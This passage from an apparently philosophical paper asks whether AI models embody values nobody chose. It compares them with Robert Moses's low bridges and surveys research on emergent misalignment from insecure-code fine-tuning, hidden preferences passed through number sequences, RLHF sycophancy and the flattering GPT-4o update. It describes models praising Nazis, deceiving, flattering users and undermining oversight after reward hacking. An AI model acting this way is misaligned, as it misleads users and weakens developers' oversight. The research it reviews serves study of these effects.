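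Klenk's definition avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the commissioners intended. But it defines embodiment in terms of the abilities an artifact gives people, and a low bridge takes one away. The sociologist Jenny Davis's vocabulary can deal with this. As Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) explain in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, she holds that an artifact may demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, depending on who is trying to do it. A low bridge allows cars through and refuses buses. This fits Klenk's approach well, and on this reading the bridge embodies the same exclusion whatever its history.

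The exclusion can still change over time. In an email that Berry (2015) quotes, the historian Thomas Haigh guesses that Caro was right at first but that buses later got lower. If newer buses in our example were only eight feet tall, the bridge would stop excluding anyone. Klenk and van de Poel would then agree that it no longer embodied exclusion, even if the commissioner had been a racist.

Many people will still feel that the racist bridge is worse than the others. That feeling is reasonable, and we can explain it without making exclusion depend on intention. A family that learns why the bridge is low has been insulted as well as inconvenienced. The bridge expresses contempt for them, as a "whites only" sign does, while an identical bridge that resulted from an oversight doesn't. An artifact's history can give people reasons to care about it, as with a mother's wedding ring, or reasons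 to hate it. So the racist bridge may embody contempt and exclusion, while the others embody only exclusion. A defender of van de Poel could reject this division, but would then need to explain why a family stuck at the bridge must know what its designer intended before they can say it excludes them.

### A chosen number and a learned weight

Several writers have compared software with Moses's bridges. Longo and Coeckelbergh report that Lucas Introna and David Wood argue that facial recognition systems are political in the same sense, because their design includes some interests and excludes others. The comparison is fair about effects, since software can shut people out as reliably as a low bridge can, but it is misleading about where those effects came from.

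Somebody chose the height of every bridge in the three histories. Even the careless engineer wrote "nine feet" on a drawing, though without thinking about its effect. An honest engineer could therefore say what the number was for. Nobody chooses a model's weights in this way, and no developer could say what a particular weight was for. There is also no reason to expect one weight to correspond to flattery as the clearance corresponds to the exclusion of buses. The oversight history is the closest of the three to the flattering chatbot, but still not very close, because the engineer overlooked the effect of a feature he had chosen, while the developers did not even choose the feature.

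Developers do choose some numbers, such as β in the worked example about essays, where a low value turned a mild preference among raters into almost constant agreement. Such a setting is the closest thing in training to a clearance on a drawing, and one can ask whether the developers chose it to produce flattery, chose it for another reason while knowing the effect, or never considered the effect. But β produced that result only in combination with the raters' preferences and the starting model, so a developer can't work out from β alone whether the chatbot will flatter, whereas anyone who knows the heights of a bridge and a bus can work out whether the bus will fit.

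The histories of trained models are harder to sort. The commissioner in the cost-saving history knows about the exclusion before anyone pours the concrete, but a chatbot's developers may learn about its flattery only when they test the finished model or when users complain. The model's history could then begin as an oversight and become the equivalent of the cost-saving history if the company keeps the model in service because retraining is expensive.

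It also matters how easily people can change the artifact. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that social media algorithms, which are constantly recalibrated, have less determinate politics than the bridges. This is plausible for a feed that adjusts daily. Between updates, a chatbot with fixed weights is more like a bridge, although its makers can replace it much faster, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT. Shapiro's remark about legislation suggests why this matters. If Moses did what Shapiro claimed, he used concrete because it would outlast the officials who agreed with him. Publicly released model weights may last in a similar way, since the company can correct its own version but can't recall the copies.

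Trained models are easier to study than bridges in one respect. Developers can go back to an earlier version of a model, change the reward or the data, and train it again. If the flattery disappears when they stop rewarding agreement, they have evidence that the reward contributed to it. Historians have to rely on archives because they can't rerun the 1920s to test whether Moses would have built higher bridges with a larger budget.

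## Training experiments that produce values nobody chose

Since 2025, several research groups have rerun training with one thing changed at a time, and some of their models acquired tendencies that nobody had asked for. The best-known result began as an accident. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 Python coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned because it conflicts with what developers want from a model, and they call the effect emergent misalignment because it spreads well beyond the task in the training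 data.

Betley's group did choose one bad value, because they deliberately trained the model to give users unsafe code. But nobody chose the model's praise for Nazis, and there was no such praise in the coding examples.

### The same code with a different request

To find out what caused the spread, Betley's group made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still flawed, but the users asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class about security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the standard test, a set of eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second model scores the alignment of each answer from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned.

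The teaching control shows that learning to write flawed code isn't enough to produce the misalignment. Betley's group suggested that the request matters because a well-meaning assistant might give flawed code to a teacher but not to an unsuspecting user. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) found that identical answers would push the model's weights in different directions depending on the request before them. Because he first subtracted the average push, which removes whatever the two datasets teach in common, his result shows that the two lessons differ but not that they are opposites overall.

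A later study found misalignment that the control had appeared to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and added a note to the test questions saying that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. The model then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed close to zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% under the same conditions. The teaching request therefore greatly reduced the effect, but in GPT-4.1 it also hid some of the misalignment that remained.

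The effect doesn't depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong advice. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong advice but not the correct advice. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

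In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so it would be misleading to say that they had all acquired a single disvalue, malice. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

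### How stable the misalignment is

Even a badly misaligned model usually behaves well. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. That is enough to count as a disposition, since a stable tendency can appear in a regular fraction of cases rather than all of them.

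Whether these values appear also depends on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the models were asked to answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data but contained no harmful request, the rate rose to 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

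Results that look reassuring can be hard to interpret. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained half on bad advice and half on ordinary chat, and reports clear misalignment in only one, at 18%. The other five may be harmless, or they may misbehave only when something reminds them of the bad advice.

Training on good examples afterwards seems to reduce misalignment more than mixing them in. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found some misalignment with the Python template, but only in 0.41% of answers. A company would still want to know about this disposition, though it is far weaker than it was before the training on good examples.

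The form of the training data matters as well as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the substance the same. These and similar changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The researchers also measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The farther away the prompt was, the less misaligned the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73.

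A chatbot that turns cruel when asked to fill in a Python template still has a stable disposition to be cruel in that situation. Most users would never see it, but a programmer might see it every day, so anyone who says that the model embodies cruelty should state the conditions that trigger it.

### Did training select for malice?

Training selected for flawed code because flawed code lowered the loss. It never scored an answer about Nazis or bank robbery. But a general tendency to harm users would also make flawed code more likely, so training may have selected for that tendency too, even though most of its effects never came up in training.

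Wang and colleagues found something like this tendency inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, to look for patterns that had become more active after fine-tuning, and called one of them the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models removed much of their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related patterns in four other models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harm. The capacity to play a villain therefore seems to come from the base model, and fine-tuning made it more active.

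Giordani disputes this explanation, arguing that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens earlier training in good behaviour and lets the base model's habits return. This may be partly right, but Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It wasn't generally misaligned at first but became so after training on bad advice, which is hard to explain as a loss of safety training. Li and colleagues object to the persona explanation because misalignment from fine-tuning declines with distance from the training data, and a model simply told to be evil doesn't show the same decline. They also found that the internal pattern behind misalignment can be quite different in a model trained on code and one trained on advice.

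Changing a pattern in a finished model shows that the pattern affects its answers, but not that it helped the model during training. A more direct test would suppress the pattern from the start of training and see whether the model learned to write flawed code more slowly. If it did, the pattern was part of what training selected for. There is already some evidence that a model can learn a narrow bad behaviour without malice. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Soligo and colleagues taught a model such a behaviour without the broad misalignment by penalising it for moving away from the original model. Malice may still help a model during training, even if it isn't necessary.

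Reinforcement learning gives the best reason to suspect selection. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for insecure code or wrong advice that it had produced itself. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy". If the character helped produce the rewarded answers, training kept it partly for that reason. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what caused its answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

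### A preference hidden in numbers

A model can also pick up a preference from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

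1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", which was a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had received no such instruction, and asked both students for their favourite animal.

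Students often, but not always, acquired the teacher's favourite. With Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made students less likely to name those animals. Students acquired preferences for politicians more strongly. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model.

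A love of elephants is hardly a moral value, but people who ask a chatbot about politics have reason to object to a hidden political preference. In the experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher model its preference. But companies often train new models on older models' answers, and they could pass on a preference they didn't know the older model had.

Cloud's group found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, and concluded that it required a shared base. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small models whose training histories they could compare. When teacher and student were the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and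 had read their training text in a different order, 19% of students did so, typically by less than one point. A shared base therefore isn't necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without one.

The method of fine-tuning matters too. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank is a number that limits how complicated the addition can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues think this pattern arose because the earlier experiments didn't adjust the size of the training steps to each rank. When Feng's team made that adjustment, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences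 from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the lowest possible rank named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained.

"Artifact" is probably too strong a word, since Tang and colleagues also produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights. But Nief and colleagues show that the preference can be fragile. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. Up to 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when it was tested with the same instruction, but about 1% did when the instruction called it Qwen. Anyone who tested the student only as Qwen would have missed the preference.

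Feng and colleagues found that measures meant to keep a model close to its starting point often made the hidden preference stronger. One of these measures was to raise β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model in the essay example. In that example, a higher β kept the chatbot from exaggerating the raters' preference for agreement. But in one of Feng's experiments, which selected pairs of answers that fitted a hidden preference, a higher β strengthened the transfer of that preference. So a developer can't assume that a setting that reduces one unchosen disposition will also reduce another.

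The numbers are also a better test of selection than insecure code. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. This shift changes what the model says about animals and slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student model trained on those numbers learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, its numbers no longer passed on the preference. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model made the copy better at predicting the teacher's numbers.

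Training therefore favoured the shift, which lowered the loss, but not the love of cats, because the student never had to answer a question about animals. By the selection account, the shift has a function and the love of cats is a side effect, like the harmful effect of a useful gene. That fits the definition, but it is awkward if the preference is for a politician, because the same internal change produces both the number predictions and the political bias.

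### What raters reward

Experiments on sycophancy, meaning flattery and needless agreement, are closer to commercial training. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one. Accuracy can't explain that preference, although the sycophantic answer may also have been warmer or better written.

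*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy become stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on raters' choices. But it describes the evidence as mostly observational. Researchers often can't tell whether the cause is the reward model, the method that trains the chatbot on its scores, or the combination of the two.

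The formula from the essay example can be extended to show how amplification works. Suppose training finds the best balance between reward and the cost of moving. Then, as β falls and 1/β grows:

change in the share of agreeing answers, per unit of 1/β = covariance of agreement and reward

If the chatbot's agreeing answers tend to score higher than its other answers, the covariance between agreement and score is positive. Training then makes agreement more common, even if something else about those answers earned the higher scores.

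For example, suppose half of a chatbot's answers are warm. It agrees with the user in 80% of its warm answers and 40% of its cool ones, or 60% overall. The reward model gives one point for warmth and none for agreement. With β at about 0.455, training raises the share of warm answers from 50% to 90%, which raises agreement to 76%. If the reward model had given the point for agreement instead, agreement would have risen to about 93%.

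If only warmth earns reward, the chatbot still agrees in 80% of its warm answers after training, but if agreement earns reward, that figure rises to about 97%. Developers could therefore look for selection by comparing equally warm answers from before and after training. The comparison is less clear in real training, because a change in one kind of answer can affect another, as the misaligned models show. But a large rise in agreement among equally warm answers would be good evidence that warmth alone isn't responsible.

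*Via Negativa* goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because raters can't express everything they care about by choosing between two answers. This seems too pessimistic. More data of the same kind may not help, but developers can change which answers raters compare, or tell them which one is correct.

### Preferences that researchers can measure

The experiments so far test for particular tendencies. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure a model's preferences as a whole. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks whether language models merely repeat opinions from their training text or have coherent values that shape their decisions. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Mazeika's group described 500 possible outcomes and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an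 average utility, μ, and some random variation, σ:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the gap between the utilities into the probability that the language model chooses A. If the gap is one and each variance is one half, that probability is about 84%. The model's choices are coherent if a single set of utilities predicts choices that researchers left out when fitting it.

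*Utility Engineering* concludes that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and its basic measurement has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also reports that the coherence found in *Utility Engineering* survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing and added irrelevant text.

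But other studies have found that models' choices change with the order of the options or the format of the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It proposes that a model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. For example, a model might rank policies by lives saved in one conversation and by fairness in another. A single ranking could still predict most choices, since two sensible rankings of policies will agree on many pairs.

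*LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that the setting in which people use a model can reshape its preferences. A new setting is a larger change than a new phrasing, so a preference could survive rewording but not a change of setting. A preference that holds only in a questionnaire is still a disposition, but it tells us little about the model as people use it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* compares measured preferences with behaviour and finds a gap between them. Similarly, a person may rank charity above luxury on a form and then spend her money on luxuries. The ranking isn't meaningless, but it would be odd to say that her spending embodied charity.

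A model's own preferences are different from its guesses about other people's. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that a model's estimates of what a person would pay for various items don't fit any single set of utilities. This is a reason not to let a model shop for someone unsupervised, but a model could judge a person's tastes poorly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

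Even perfect coherence wouldn't show that nobody chose the preferences. *Utility Engineering* describes values that emerge without explicit programming, but a company may have deliberately trained its model to prefer some outcomes, and other preferences may come from the opinions in ordinary text. Measuring the finished model can't separate these sources or show what training selected for. Researchers would have to measure the same preferences after each stage of training, then repeat a stage with different data. Until they do, measured preferences are weaker evidence of unchosen values than emergent misalignment, where the controls differ from the misaligned models in known ways.

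### Laboratory models and deliberate copies

The researchers chose data that were likely to have a visible effect, such as thousands of examples of bad medical advice. Companies don't normally train chatbots on such data, and most real training data are much more mixed. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written naturally, they got broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and found more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight, but no broad misalignment. But Domingues and colleagues cite a report of emergent misalignment in a company's production training, so the effect isn't confined to artificial data.

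Most of these studies use one language model to judge another's answers. Li and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That is good enough to detect large gaps between misaligned models and their controls, but not to take exact percentages, such as a rate of 7.1%, at face value.

Once researchers can repeat an effect, they can also produce it on purpose. Betley's group didn't expect their coding model to praise Nazis, but later researchers trained models on the same data because they wanted misaligned models to study. By van de Poel's definition, the first model did not embody malice, but the later ones arguably do, because their makers deliberately used a method known to produce it and succeeded. Yet the data, the method and the models' answers may be the same in both cases.

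This is Klenk's objection from replicas, with real models in place of imaginary ones. Van de Poel could answer that the later researchers made something different, a tool for studying misalignment, and that their use plan is to keep it away from the public. But then it is doubtful that they designed it for malice, just as a laboratory that grows a virus to test vaccines hasn't designed the virus to cause illness. The selection account treats both models the same way, because the same data and method produced them.

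## Unchosen values in deployed systems

Experiments on laboratory models show that training can produce dispositions nobody asked for, but not how often this happens in products. Some AI companies now publish documents stating how their models should behave, a kind of record that historians of Moses's bridges lack. Anyone can compare the aims stated in these documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, with how the models actually behave.

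Developers also use such documents in training. In one method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In another, developers break the rules into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains profanity, and turn the results into a reward. Van de Poel's definition requires that a model serve a value because its designers aimed at it, and here we can see both the aim and at least one route from the aim to the behaviour. This is better evidence than one engineer's memory of what Moses told him, though a company may publish aims that it makes little effort to reach, and the people who set the rewards may want something else.

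### Where the written rules run out

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations that model specs fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The team also wrote versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, and the researchers selected about 300,000 that differed enough to draw different behaviour.

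Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A further model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Each request involves two values, so the twelve answers yield two sets of scores:

disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations

If six models scored 2 and the other six scored 5, the disagreement would be 1.5, the lowest level the researchers counted as high. They found substantial divergence on more than 70,000 requests.

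Models from different companies may diverge simply because the companies want different things, so it is more useful to compare five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues asked three models from different companies to judge whether each answer complied with the spec, and used the majority verdict. In a random sample of requests, all five models passed 76.1% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. On requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, those figures were 17.9% and 5.1%. If five quite different answers to a request all fail, there may be no answer that complies with the spec.

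Some rules in the Model Spec seem to conflict. Models are meant to assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information, so a model can break a rule however it responds to a request that might come from a researcher or a criminal. The rules also leave gaps. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all these answers, though a frightened user would find some much more useful than others.

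The models can also agree with each other while departing from the Model Spec. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the Model Spec, models should present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. That reading is debatable, since the spec also calls for factual accuracy, and a public controversy about vaccines doesn't make them any less safe. The judges also disagreed about which answers were problematic. Any two of them agreed on roughly 70% of the answers, and Claude flagged 48.1%, compared with about 36% for each of the others.

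Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they were testing a competitor's document. Claude models also wrote most of the requests and created the scoring scales. Both are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages, though anyone can read the contradictions for themselves. The requests were also designed to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users run into a gap.

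*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when the text doesn't settle an answer, raters and training algorithms must decide between principles, which gives them a great deal of discretion. A gap can be deliberate, as when a hospital tells a new doctor to use her judgment. In that case the company has designed for good judgment but not for any particular answer. If the gap is an oversight, the model's tendency comes from a question the company never considered, just as the engineer never thought about buses.

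Zhang and colleagues found that models from one company often share priorities. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed, and some expressed the value 4.5 times as often as others. The researchers guess that developers gave these values less thought when they shaped their models' characters. If so, these values are good candidates for unchosen ones, but the guess needs testing. A shared priority could also be unchosen if it came from training text that nobody selected to instil it.

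### What Claude does in ordinary use

The list of 3,307 values comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had another Claude model read the conversations and name the values that Claude's answers expressed. They defined a value as any normative consideration that guides how the model arrives at a response. If a user complains about her job and Claude suggests that she propose a new role for herself, the label might be "personal agency".

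Most of the values that *Values in the Wild* found in Claude's conversations fit Anthropic's stated aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Claude supported the values users expressed far more often than it resisted them, and it resisted strongly in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when somebody wanted harmful or unethical content. Other values, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, depended on the subject. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen thousands of specific values one by one, but many of them look like sensible applications of the general aims it did choose.

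The researchers also found a few values that Anthropic did not intend. "Dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation" each appeared in fewer than 0.16% of conversations, and mostly in about 0.01%, or around thirty conversations in the sample. The researchers suspected that users had found ways around Claude's training, and passed the cases to Anthropic's safety teams. If a user has to work hard to get such an answer, it is closer to misuse than to a flaw that shows up in normal use. Still, frequency across all conversations is a poor measure of a disposition. The misaligned models that misbehaved mainly inside a Python template would also look nearly harmless in a survey like this if few users asked for Python templates.

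The study's method could also miss unchosen values. The privacy rules removed any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the data exclude the rarest tendencies. The method also labels answers by the values they seem to express. If Claude praised a weak business plan, the label might well be "encouragement", with no record that the praise was false. Huang and colleagues found that in 20.1% of its supportive responses, Claude repeated a value the user had expressed, and they leave open whether this is appropriate or sycophantic.

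"Values in the Wild" acknowledges that using Claude to judge Claude may introduce bias, since Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness. Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time, but a reviewer who accepts "encouragement" as a fair label has not checked whether the encouragement was deserved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its product look good. But it published the list of values and their frequencies, including the undesirable ones, and nobody outside the company could have studied these conversations.

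### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o's flattery is a clearer case, because OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a brief first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), who writes about software, called that explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service failure.

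In the longer account, OpenAI says it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, there was already some pressure towards flattery, and the update removed part of what opposed it.

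Laboratory results on what raters reward make this explanation plausible, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. But OpenAI called its assessment early, and it does not report retraining the model without the new feedback signal. So we don't know how much of the flattery came from that signal, or whether the signal rewarded agreement itself or something that usually came with it.

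OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

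The trial with users could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that training had rewarded. Flattery may help a model do well in such a trial. Training had made the model more agreeable, and if that helped it beat the version it replaced, the decision to release it was a further round of selection for agreeableness. But users may have liked something else about the update, such as its better memory.

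By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The reported effect of the prompt change suggests that the flattery depended partly on the instructions, as misalignment did in some laboratory models.

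OpenAI had reasons to describe the flattery as an accident, but it also admitted overruling its own testers, which a company would be unlikely to invent. I see no good reason to doubt that the flattery was unintended. Van de Poel's definition and the selection account therefore conflict over GPT-4o much as they did over the imaginary chatbot, except that here we lack the experiment that would show what training selected for. GPT-4o's history falls somewhere between the oversight and cost-saving versions of the bridge example, because the testers did warn that something felt off, but their warning was much vaguer than an engineer's warning that the buses won't fit.

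### Do recommenders feed echo chambers?

Social media companies trained their systems on users' reactions long before chatbot developers did. Van de Poel gives the hypothetical example of a recommender that fosters echo chambers and so contributes to untruth and disrespect. Researchers have studied real feeds that resemble it.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They compared the tweets that the platform's ranking algorithm chose for each participant with those the participant would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets and said that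 these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. These findings are good evidence for the part of van de Poel's example about disrespect.

The evidence about echo chambers is weaker. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the usual algorithm had narrowed what people saw. But the chronological feed did not significantly change users' political attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation or on belief in false claims (*Like-minded sources on Facebook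 are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

The part about untruth has the least support. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that the algorithm had been filtering some of it out. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues object, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), that Meta, which owns both platforms, had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the algorithm may filter less in normal times.

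Newer experiments on X (formerly Twitter) show that a feed can change attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on moved users towards conservative positions on some issues, but turning it off did not move them back. With the algorithm on, users started following conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, which may help explain why studies that only switched an algorithm off found so little. Turning the algorithm on didn't make people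 significantly more hostile to the other party, so this experiment doesn't support the usual account of echo chambers either.

The philosophers' standard example, echo chambers, therefore doesn't describe recommenders in general very well. Hostility would be a more accurate example. Van de Poel's argument can still hold, because a definition has to work for possible cases as well as real ones. The mismatch is a bigger problem for his duty to redesign, which begins when a harm becomes systematic, because designers who misidentify the harm may make things worse. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility but may also have strengthened echo chambers.

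### Values that come from text alone

Studying what a chatbot absorbs from text alone requires a base model, which has not yet been trained on clicks or ratings, but most companies now release only models with further training. For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) had early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it between June and October 2021. About 93% of its training text was in English, much of it from the United States. The researchers, who between them had ties to ten countries, gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear values and asked it to summarize them.

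Given an Australian firearms law that calls gun possession a privilege conditional on public safety, GPT-3 produced a warning that the government would eventually confiscate all firearms and end the right to self-defence, and a call for Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. It also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on supposed differences between the sexes, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a message about controlling immigration. It preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language written to win agreement among many countries resists this kind of change. Alternatively, the training text may already have contained many faithful summaries of these well-known documents.

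People disagree about gun rights, so not everyone will call the model's slant a disvalue. But a summary that reverses a law's meaning misleads readers on either side.

The study shows that such reversals happened, but not how often. The team ran each English text through the model six times and treated a change in even one summary as worth reporting, and the published examples are not a representative sample. OpenAI was also changing the model during the tests without documenting the changes, and nobody can repeat the tests because the original model no longer exists. It would have helped to include American texts that the model might have pulled in the opposite direction, since a model that is merely bad at summarising would distort all kinds of texts. Johnson and colleagues describe tendencies that GPT-3's training text produced, and do not claim that the model held fixed values.

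By van de Poel's definition, GPT-3 embodied neither gun rights nor their opposite, unless OpenAI chose the training text for the sake of such values. On the selection account, the answer depends on what training rewarded. In many American passages about gun laws, the next words are a warning about confiscation, so training rewarded that slant there. But it equally rewarded the language of public safety wherever that came next. Overall, training selected for a tendency to match the values of the surrounding text, which GPT-3 failed to do with the Australian law. On this account, a base model embodies no single political outlook, though it may reliably express one in response to certain texts.

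### A disposition found before release

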